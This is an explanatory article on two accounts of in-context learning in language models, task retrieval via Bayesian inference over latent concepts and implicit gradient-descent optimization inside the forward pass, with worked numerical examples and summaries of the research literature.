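# Task retrieval and implicit optimization as accounts of in-context learning

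## What are the two accounts of in-context learning?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay as they are. Suppose someone types this:

> hot → cold
> up → down
> dark →

A capable model continues with "light", even though nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, or shot, which pairs an input with its output. "Dark" is the query, the new input that the model must answer.

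Researchers have two accounts of why a model given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" answers "light". In the first, task retrieval, the model learned to produce opposites from its training text, and the demonstrations only identify which of its many known tasks applies. "Hot → cold" makes translation into French unlikely, and "up → down" strengthens the case for opposites. In the second, implicit optimization, the demonstrations work as a very small training set. While processing the prompt, the model fits a rule that takes "hot" to "cold" and "up" to "down", then applies that rule to "dark". In the strongest version of this account, the fitting resembles gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model.

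Both accounts predict the same word, so this prompt can't be used to tell them apart. The second account also depends on pretraining. The two word pairs contain no information about "dark", so any rule fitted to them has to work on a representation of word meanings that the model already has. The accounts differ on what the demonstrations add to that representation.

### From prompt to prediction

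A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in detail. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. GPT-3, the 2020 model that made in-context learning famous, has 96 layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network, each of which adds its output to the running vector at a token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into scores for the next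 token.

Because every part contributes by addition, an experimenter can subtract one part's contribution, or add a vector taken from another prompt, and see how the answer changes. Much of the evidence about in-context learning comes from these interventions.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

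$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well the content at position $j$ matches the query the head computes at position $i$. The demonstrations can affect the model's prediction after "dark →" only through sums like this one.

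A forward pass is one run from the prompt's tokens to the next-token probabilities. During pretraining, the developer runs forward passes on an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and uses gradient descent to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Prompting uses only forward passes, so $W_{OV}$ stays fixed while the $x_j$ and $a_{ij}$ differ from prompt to prompt. If a model learns anything from its demonstrations, the result must be stored in these temporary quantities.

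One simple circuit shows how a network can pick up something new while its weights stay fixed. A token induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each position. The induction head can then search for positions whose previous token matches the current one. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs of heads in two-layer models but never in one-layer models. The rule works for any tokens, including random strings absent from the training text.

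On the opposites prompt, though, literal copying would favor a wrong answer. The last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows were followed by "cold" and "down", so a strict token induction head would push the model toward one of those words. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, conjectured that large models contain looser versions, which look for similar earlier tokens rather than identical ones and predict something similar to what followed them.

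### Retrieval, learning and optimization

The two stories contain three separate claims.

In *task retrieval*, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it already learned in pretraining. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) uses this term; some papers prefer "task recognition" or "task location". In *task learning*, the model uses the demonstrations to learn an input-output mapping that it did not learn in pretraining, whatever the algorithm. *Implicit optimization* is the claim that the model's layers do this by carrying out steps like those of gradient descent during the forward pass. The network's own weights don't change during the pass, so the steps would have to improve a much smaller model that exists only in the activations, the temporary vectors that the network computes.

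Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave retrieval a strict formal definition. A model that only recognizes the task makes the same prediction whether or not it knows which output belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

If the outputs in the example are swapped, so that "hot" goes with "down" and "up" with "cold", such a model should still answer "light". The definition is useful for experiments but narrower than the general idea. A model that had stored both a sentiment task and the same task with its labels reversed would need the pairings to tell which one it faced, but it would still be choosing between stored tasks. So if changing the pairings changes a model's answers, that doesn't establish learning, although unchanged answers do suggest retrieval.

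Evidence that a model learns from its prompt does not establish that it uses gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers only on linear regression. Each prompt held up to 40 pairs of an input vector and a number, generated by a hidden set of coefficients. The coefficients changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to work them out each time. The team then compared the transformers' predictions with those of textbook methods. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models of two to four layers best matched ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, and models of eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

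All of these models learned in context, but one step of gradient descent best described only the shallowest. Matching outputs also don't establish which procedure a model uses. For example, a closed-form formula gives the least-squares answer directly, and many small gradient steps starting from zero converge to the same answer.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two hypotheses that are often presented together. The first is that *some* setting of a transformer's weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining on text do this for any well-defined task. Constructions and regression experiments support the first, but this doesn't establish that the account applies to language models. The paper compared in-context learning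 with actual gradient descent on the same demonstrations in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. It leaves the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

A good fit to Bayes' rule doesn't by itself favor either account, though writers often apply the word "Bayesian" to retrieval alone. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives each candidate task a weight before any demonstrations, and uses the demonstrations to update it to a posterior. If the candidates are a short list of memorized tasks, this is retrieval. But a prior can also cover a continuous range of tasks, nearly all of them absent from the model's training data, and updating it then looks like learning. Lin and Lee derive both modes from a single Bayesian predictor, and Akyürek and colleagues found that their larger regression models matched the Bayes-optimal answer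 on noisy data.

### How the dispute began

The question goes back to the paper that made the term "in-context learning" well known. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations per prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues chose terms that did not prejudge whether the model learned new tasks "from scratch" or recognized patterns from training. In discussing the paper's limitations, they described a spectrum between the two and guessed that different tasks sit at different points on it. They reasoned that translation must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words or using a made-up word after seeing its definition looked more like learning on the spot.

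Task retrieval was the first of the two accounts to have a theory. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) considered prompts such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Biographies in the training text often give a name and then a nationality, and in their model the demonstrations help the predictor infer that hidden pattern. Min and colleagues (2022) then reported that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones hardly hurt performance on many classification tasks, which is hard to explain if the model learns by fitting its demonstrations.

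Work supporting implicit optimization appeared within months, including the regression experiments of Akyürek and colleagues. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that one simplified attention layer can perform exactly one gradient step on a regression problem, and that training can find weights that do so. Von Oswald and colleagues claimed less than their title suggests. They expected the result to explain only part of a complex process, and allowed that gradient descent might be one of many methods behind in-context learning.

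Pan and colleagues then argued that retrieval and learning both occur, under different conditions. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) still presents the field as a contrast between task retrieval and task learning.

Part of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. In an interview quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min, the lead author of the random-label study, said that if learning means gaining an ability the model never had, then "learning has to be with gradient updates". By that definition, nothing that happens in a prompt can count as learning, whatever experiments find. The definitions above avoid this problem because they concern whether pretraining supplied a particular mapping.

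### Two measurements under one name

"In-context learning" also refers to two different quantities. Brown and colleagues meant few-shot accuracy, or how often the model answers a query correctly after some demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly for how much easier it is to predict tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. They measured this by subtracting the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. A more negative result means the model has gained more from the intervening text.

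A language model's loss can fall over the course of a text that contains no task. Three pages into a novel, the model can use the characters' names, the period and the author's habits to predict the next word. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that a model trained to predict text from mixed sources has to improve in this way, because earlier tokens carry evidence about which source the text comes from. This fall in loss is real adaptation to context, but it does not show that the model can learn a new rule from five examples.

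Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that few-shot accuracy and the falling-loss measure can depend on different parts of a network. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights, they disabled either token induction heads or heads that contribute to function vectors, which are summed head outputs that can make a model do a task without demonstrations. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average. Disabling the function-vector heads sharply cut accuracy on 10-shot prompts. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads that did not also rank high on the function-vector measure did about as little damage to accuracy as disabling random heads. On the falling-loss measure, disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the gap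 narrowed as models grew.

Olsson and colleagues' strongest causal evidence for induction heads concerned falling loss in small attention-only models, but later writers took it as an explanation of few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the conflicting findings. They propose calling the fall in loss "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot performance.

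Researchers still use the loss measure, with refinements. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares the loss at positions 40 to 60 with the loss over later ranges ending as late as position 4,096, and reports the early and late losses as well as their difference. This is sensible because a model can show a larger drop just by doing worse at the start.

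### A prompt with invented labels

The opposites prompt hides the disagreement because pretraining plainly covers opposites. A prompt with made-up outputs brings it closer to the surface:

> plum → zib
> hammer → mork
> pear → zib
> saw → mork
> apple →

The sensible answer is "zib". A model can already distinguish fruit from tools, but no training text paired fruit with "zib". If demonstrations could only select from a fixed stock of complete input-output mappings, none would fit, and the model could at best guess between the two labels it had been given. A model that learns the mapping should beat chance and usually do better with more demonstrations.

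Pan and colleagues ran this kind of test on 16 classification datasets, replacing meaningful labels with digits, letters or symbols. They reassigned these at random for every prompt because models associated even "0" with "negative". Accuracy rose with model size and, in the larger models, with the number of demonstrations. When the demonstrations instead had ordinary labels assigned at random, models could rely only on retrieval. They still beat chance, but larger models and more demonstrations improved accuracy little. Wei and colleagues, in a 2023 study summarized by The Gradient, found a similar effect of model size with labels such as "foo" and "bar".

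That is good evidence against retrieval from a fixed stock of complete mappings, but weaker evidence against a more flexible kind of retrieval. Pretraining on tables, glossaries and computer code could have taught the model a general procedure, such as "sort the items by type and repeat the label that goes with each type." The demonstrations might only trigger this procedure and supply the details. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

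The learning account is also ambiguous. A model might reach "zib" by fitting a small classifier to the four pairs through something like gradient steps. Or an attention head might match "apple" to the similar words "plum" and "pear" and copy the label that followed them. Olsson and colleagues proposed this looser form of induction, which involves no explicit error to reduce. The contrast is disputed, since von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

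## What does it mean for a model to locate a task it already knows?

A post from the Stanford AI Lab, based on Xie and colleagues' theory of task retrieval, describes in-context learning as "locating" something the model learned in pretraining. In the theory, the model averages over every candidate task, and the demonstrations change how much weight each one gets. The model therefore never has to choose one task, although "locating" suggests a search that ends in a choice.

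### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues start from the training text rather than the network. In their account, each document has a latent concept $\theta$, a hidden variable that governs the text's structure, such as the usual order of facts in a biography.

They model each concept as a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The concept sets the probability of each move. To generate a document, they draw a concept from the prior $p(\theta)$ and run its process, so the pretraining text is a mixture of many such processes.

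A network that fits this mixture perfectly outputs only next-token probabilities, but probability theory determines what those must be. Given $n$ demonstrations $S_n$ and a query $x_{\text{test}}$, the probability of the answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) = \int_\theta p(y \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S_n, x_{\text{test}})\, d\theta$$

The first factor is the prediction under one concept, and the second is that concept's posterior weight. Write $L_n(\theta)$ for the probability that concept $\theta$ gives to the whole prompt, and $\theta^*$ for the true concept. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{n r_n(\theta)}$, with

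$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{\log L_n(\theta) - \log L_n(\theta^*)}{n}$$

This quantity compares, per demonstration, how well the two concepts predict the prompt. For $\theta^*$, the exponential is always 1. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value for another concept, that concept's weight shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, and the average comes to consist almost entirely of $\theta^*$.

### Why an unnatural prompt can still work

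Prompts don't look like documents. In "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the text jumps from a nationality to a new person, where a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. The prompt is therefore improbable even under the correct concept, and these jumps could drown out the evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that they don't if $\theta^*$ is distinguishable from every rival $\theta$:

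$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in a demonstration. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how much worse, on average, the rival predicts the $j$-th token. The terms on the right bound the harmful effects of each demonstration's abrupt start and of the delimiter, such as a line break, between demonstrations. When the condition holds, the predictor's error approaches the lowest achievable level as $n$ grows.

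Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet, since each token adds evidence to the left side while the right side stays fixed. Some rival tasks may still be too similar to the correct one to rule out, but they also lead to similar answers, and under further assumptions the excess error falls roughly as $1/k$. Because the sum includes the input tokens as well as the output, a demonstration with a wrong label can still help to identify the task, which fits the finding that random labels often do little harm.

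This guarantee covers only the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a version for finite numbers. It allows for imperfect pretraining and other kinds of mixtures, provided that no task's prior falls below some minimum and that passages on either side of a delimiter are nearly independent. They concluded that the demonstrations do more to identify the task than to teach it. However, their proof concerns tasks already in the pretraining mixture, which the model only had to identify. It therefore shows that identification is enough for familiar tasks, but leaves open whether language models do anything more.

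### A small world with five concepts

Xie and colleagues also built GINC, a synthetic dataset designed to match their theory. It has five concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They then prompted these networks with up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each.

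Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. The LSTM result suggests that attention isn't necessary for this kind of in-context learning. The learning depended instead on the structure of the data. When the team trained a transformer on a single concept, more demonstrations no longer helped. Training on random token transitions also failed, even though the network saw every possible transition.

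The theory doesn't explain all of these results. At this vocabulary size, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss on the pretraining data, but the 16-layer model was more accurate in context (85% against 81%). If in-context accuracy depended only on how well a model fit the pretraining distribution, the two models should have been about equally accurate.

Xie and colleagues also tested prompts from five new concepts that the training data did not contain, and in-context learning failed. A pure retrieval system should fail here, because no number of demonstrations can locate a task the model hasn't learned. They suggested, but did not test, that if a concept splits into semantics and syntax, a model might handle an unseen pairing of the two by using general operations such as copying or reordering.

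### How quickly the demonstrations win

A small calculation shows how retrieval appears in a model's behavior. Suppose a model knows two versions of sentiment classification, an ordinary one in which glowing reviews are labeled "positive" and a flipped one in which they are labeled "negative". The flipped version is rare in the training text, so its prior odds are 1 to 999. Labels are noisy, so a glowing review gets the label "negative" 90% of the time in the flipped version and 10% in the ordinary one. Each demonstration that pairs a glowing review with "negative" therefore favors the flipped version by 9 to 1.

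Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 9 for each demonstration. After three demonstrations, the odds are $9^3 = 729$ to 999, which is a probability of $729/(729+999) \approx 0.42$. The last column below gives the model's prediction for a new glowing review, an average of the two versions' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities.

| Demonstrations | Odds of flipped task | Posterior probability | Chance of answering "negative" |
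|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9 : 999 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 81 : 999 | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 729 : 999 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 6,561 : 999 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 59,049 : 999 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The first two demonstrations barely change the answer, the third and fourth reverse it, and any after the fifth add almost nothing, even though each demonstration supplies the same amount of evidence. The log odds rise linearly, and the sudden switch appears only when the odds are converted to a probability.

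A low prior delays the switch only slightly. If the flipped task were a thousand times rarer still, the model would need about three more demonstrations to reach even odds. The plateau, here at 0.90, depends on the stored task, because further demonstrations can't improve the model's performance on that task once the model has located it.

On real prompts, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found the same slow start, rapid change and plateau in Llama-3.1-8B, but to model it they had to assume that evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a smoothly falling loss curve may hide abrupt shifts from one hypothesis to another.

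### Are language models Bayesian at all?

All of this assumes that a trained network roughly follows Bayes' rule. If it does, and the order of the demonstrations carries no information, the network should be exchangeable, meaning that it gives a set of examples the same joint probability in any order. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, an exchangeable predictor behaves exactly as if it had a prior over some hidden $\theta$ and treated the examples as independent once $\theta$ is known. Researchers can therefore test for this kind of Bayesian inference using only a model's outputs.

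Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which every exchangeable predictor must have:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin. It can forecast flip 51 directly. It can also invent flips 51 to 74 by sampling from its own predictions, then forecast flip 75. The invented flips add no information about the coin, so the forecast for flip 75, averaged over many repetitions, should match the forecast for flip 51.

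Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. After 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from the Bayesian reference on a text task about symptoms and disease. The team concluded that its results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

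Falck and colleagues point out that any approximate predictor is likely to err somewhere in a long run. If a model errs at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The researchers mostly used short runs for this reason, so small errors may explain the coin results but less easily explain the bell-curve ones.

Their tasks were also artificial. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question, with its previous answers included in the context. Its average answer probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Repeatedly answering one question is also quite different from learning a task from someone else's examples, so this result only weakens the objection.

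A more basic reply is that the martingale test rules out only Bayesian predictors that assume exchangeability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats exchangeability as an assumption about how the data in a task arise, not about the network. A predictor based on a model of the data in which order matters can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail the test. Under the hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' theory, for example, one demonstration affects the probability of the next, so even the ideal predictor need not be exchangeable. The martingale result therefore counts against the claim that language models treat demonstrations as an unordered sample, but it doesn't refute the claim that they infer a latent concept.

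### What the order of demonstrations costs

Order certainly affects real models. Even on GINC, shuffling the same four demonstrations changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data. They ask instead how much worse the predictions are as a result. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q^g$ over orders. Then

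$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The left side is the average penalty for using a single order. On the right, the first term is the error that remains after averaging over orders, and $J$ is the extra error from not averaging. A model could be sensitive to order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian if both terms are small.

In their coin-flip tests both terms were small. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions cost 0.020 bits per flip more than the Bayesian ones, where a fair coin costs 1 bit. That figure alone proves little, since with so many flips simply counting heads gives nearly the same forecast. The comparison after four flips is more telling. There the order-averaged model was about 0.01 bits from the Bayesian prediction and 0.14 bits from the raw frequency of heads. (In both comparisons the team blended in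 a 1% uniform distribution to avoid infinite penalties.)

They also traced much of the order effect to position encoding, which tells a transformer where each token is in the text. When they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the variation across orders in a prediction task fell about 21-fold, and the loss rose only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first demonstration mattered most, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A fixed network has to handle both kinds of task, even though position is useful only in the second.

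On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders improved the loss by only 0.002 and left accuracy essentially unchanged. Averaging helped more when Qwen2.5-7B had to answer questions from shuffled pieces of evidence, reducing the loss by 0.10 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). "Bayesian in expectation" is a fair description of the coin experiments, but it is less certain for ordinary prompts because nobody can calculate the ideal Bayesian answer to compare with.

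### "Bayesian" over which tasks?

Even a perfect score on these tests would not support one account over the other, because the coin-flip reference has a prior over every bias from 0 to 1, including biases that no training text described.

Calling a model Bayesian rules out almost nothing unless the set of candidate tasks is specified. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) starts from a mixture of tasks that may depend on the preceding text in any way, and calls this formulation "deliberately broad". Under a formulation this broad, any language model counts as Bayesian, because the only candidate could be the model's own next-token rule, with a prior of 1. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* that a network with unlimited data and computation would reproduce its training distribution and condition on the prompt, which makes it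 a Bayesian predictor whatever that distribution contains. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) makes the more general point, while discussing Hume and causal learning, that updating explains how probabilities shift over a set of hypotheses but not how the learner came to have those hypotheses.

The choice of candidate tasks can greatly change a model's prediction. Suppose a model's training included two urns of balls, one 90% red and the other 10% red. A prompt now lists ten draws from a new urn, three of them red. If the candidates are the two known urns, the draws favor the 10% urn by $9^4 = 6{,}561$ to 1, so the model predicts red with a probability of 0.10. If the candidates are all possible urns, equally weighted, the probability is $(3+1)/(10+2) \approx 0.33$. After 300 reds in 1,000 draws, the first predictor still gives 0.10, with nearly all its weight on the 10% urn,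 and the second gives 0.30. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the first retrieves a known urn, while the second does what most people would call learning.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found both behaviors in small transformers trained on urn, regression and classification problems. They call the two idealized predictors memorizing and generalizing. Networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing predictor when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, longer training turned generalizing networks into memorizing ones.

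The boundary can be fairly sharp. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a finite list of regression tasks, each with its own eight coefficients. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched a predictor that averages the listed sets of coefficients, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrations, and they did badly on new tasks. The effect of further training data reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more data brought the networks closer to the list-based predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer for a bell-curve prior over all possible coefficients. "Non-Bayesian" in the title is relative to the list of training tasks, and the networks above the threshold were close to ideal for the wider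 prior. GINC has only five training concepts, and this lack of variety may help explain the failure on its unseen concepts.

Lin and Lee get both retrieval and learning from one predictor by giving its prior several clusters of regression tasks, each centered on a typical task. Demonstrations re-weight the clusters and shift the estimate within each one. Re-weighting dominates when there are few demonstrations, which amounts to retrieval. As more are added, the shift within clusters begins to dominate, and the predictor can settle on a task that was never at the center of any cluster. This may explain why the error of real language models sometimes rises with the first few demonstrations before it falls. The early examples may give too much weight to the wrong cluster, and the model then needs more examples to move its estimate away from that cluster's typical task.

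## What does it mean for a model to run gradient descent in its forward pass?

Implicit optimization is the claim that a network's layers fit a small inner model to the demonstrations by gradient steps. It describes how the network computes its output, whereas Bayes' rule only determines what an ideal predictor outputs. The claim is exactly true for one simplified attention layer, and we can check it by hand with just two demonstrations.

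### One attention layer, one gradient step

Suppose each input is a vector $x_i$, each output is a number $y_i$, and the inner model predicts $w \cdot x$. Its squared loss on the demonstrations is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. With step size $\eta$, one step from a starting weight $w_0$ gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

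Each demonstration pushes the weights along its own input, in proportion to the inner model's error on it. To get the prediction for a query $x_q$, take the dot product of both sides with $x_q$:

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = w_0 \cdot x_q + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The sum on the right has the form of an attention head, where $x_i \cdot x_q$ is the attention score and the error on demonstration $i$ is the content the head copies.

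Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a single attention head perform one step of gradient descent. Each demonstration occupies one token, which holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The matrices that compute the scores use only the $x$ part, another matrix computes the error, and the last one multiplies by the step size. The researchers changed a standard head only by removing the softmax, the function that makes attention weights positive and sum to one. Attention without the softmax uses the raw scores and is called linear attention.

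With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the errors are 2 and 4. One gradient step gives a weight of $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1.0$, which predicts 3.0 for a query of 3. The attention layer computes the same prediction as $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 3.0$. The demonstrations follow the rule $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6, and one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to 6.

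The weight 1.0 never appears in the attention calculation. Gradient descent combines the errors with the inputs and then applies the result to the query, while attention compares the inputs with the query first. Both orders give the same answer. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a layer that starts from zero can also be described, without a loss or an inner model, as kernel smoothing, because it adds up the known outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query.

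### What further layers add

Gradient descent and kernel smoothing give different predictions once there is a second layer. In the construction, the first layer also updates the demonstrations by subtracting from each output the model's prediction after one gradient step. This turns (1, 2) into (1, 1) and (2, 4) into (2, 2). The second layer then adds $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 1.5$, for a total of 4.5. A second gradient step also gives 4.5, since it raises the weight to 1.5. Kernel smoothing on the original outputs would instead add 3.0 at every layer, regardless of how well the model already fit the demonstrations.

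In this calculation, the demonstrations can attend to each other in both directions. In a language model, an earlier demonstration can't attend to a later one, so the same two layers would give 4.74.

Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the shallow ones. One remedy is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that each direction gets its own step size. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal one-layer linear transformer for this kind of regression takes one preconditioned step, and that stacked layers can take one step each.

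Von Oswald and colleagues found a related method, which they named GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The transformation shrinks the inputs most along the steepest directions. If the steepness is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, $\gamma = 0.05$ reduces them to 2.5 and about 0.9, so a single step size works better for both.

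Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss more fully. For least squares, the ideal weight is $S^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ now has one demonstration per row and $S = X^\top X$. Iterative Newton's method improves an estimate $M$ of $S^{-1}$ by repeating $M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$. In the example, $S = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ and $X^\top y = 10$, so the estimated weight is $10M$. In the table, Newton's method starts from $M = 0.1$ so that both methods begin at the same weight.

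| Step | Weight from gradient descent | Weight from Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 2.000 |

Each step of gradient descent here halves the remaining error, measured as a fraction of the true weight, while each step of Newton's method squares it. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that linear-attention transformers with added ReLU layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression too. The proof shows that some setting of the weights can do this, but it doesn't establish whether training produces such weights.

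### What training finds in small transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each prompt had new coefficients and typically contained ten demonstrations with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared the trained layer with their hand-built one on 10,000 new tasks. The two layers had nearly identical predictions and nearly identical sensitivities, meaning how much the output changes when the query changes.

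Two further checks show that the similarity goes beyond matching outputs. After correcting for scale, the team averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. When they tested inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained and constructed layers got worse by the same amount. A layer that used a different method would have no particular reason to fail in the same way.

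The match weakens as the networks become more realistic. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, so the team needed GD++ to describe them. For five layers with separate weights, this meant fitting a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, and the simple blending test no longer worked. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critical post about this research, objects that switching to GD++ gave the team free parameters to adjust until the results fit. It also argues that the one-layer result is largely due to linearity, because one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, which a linear layer can easily represent. Both points have some merit, but they don't explain the shared failures outside the training range.

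A single softmax layer could not match gradient descent. The running example shows one reason. Softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer outputs a weighted average of 2 and 4, which is 3.9. If the query doubles to 6, a linear model's prediction should double as well, but the weighted average rises only to 4.0. Deeper softmax networks came closer after small changes to the architecture, but not as close as linear ones.

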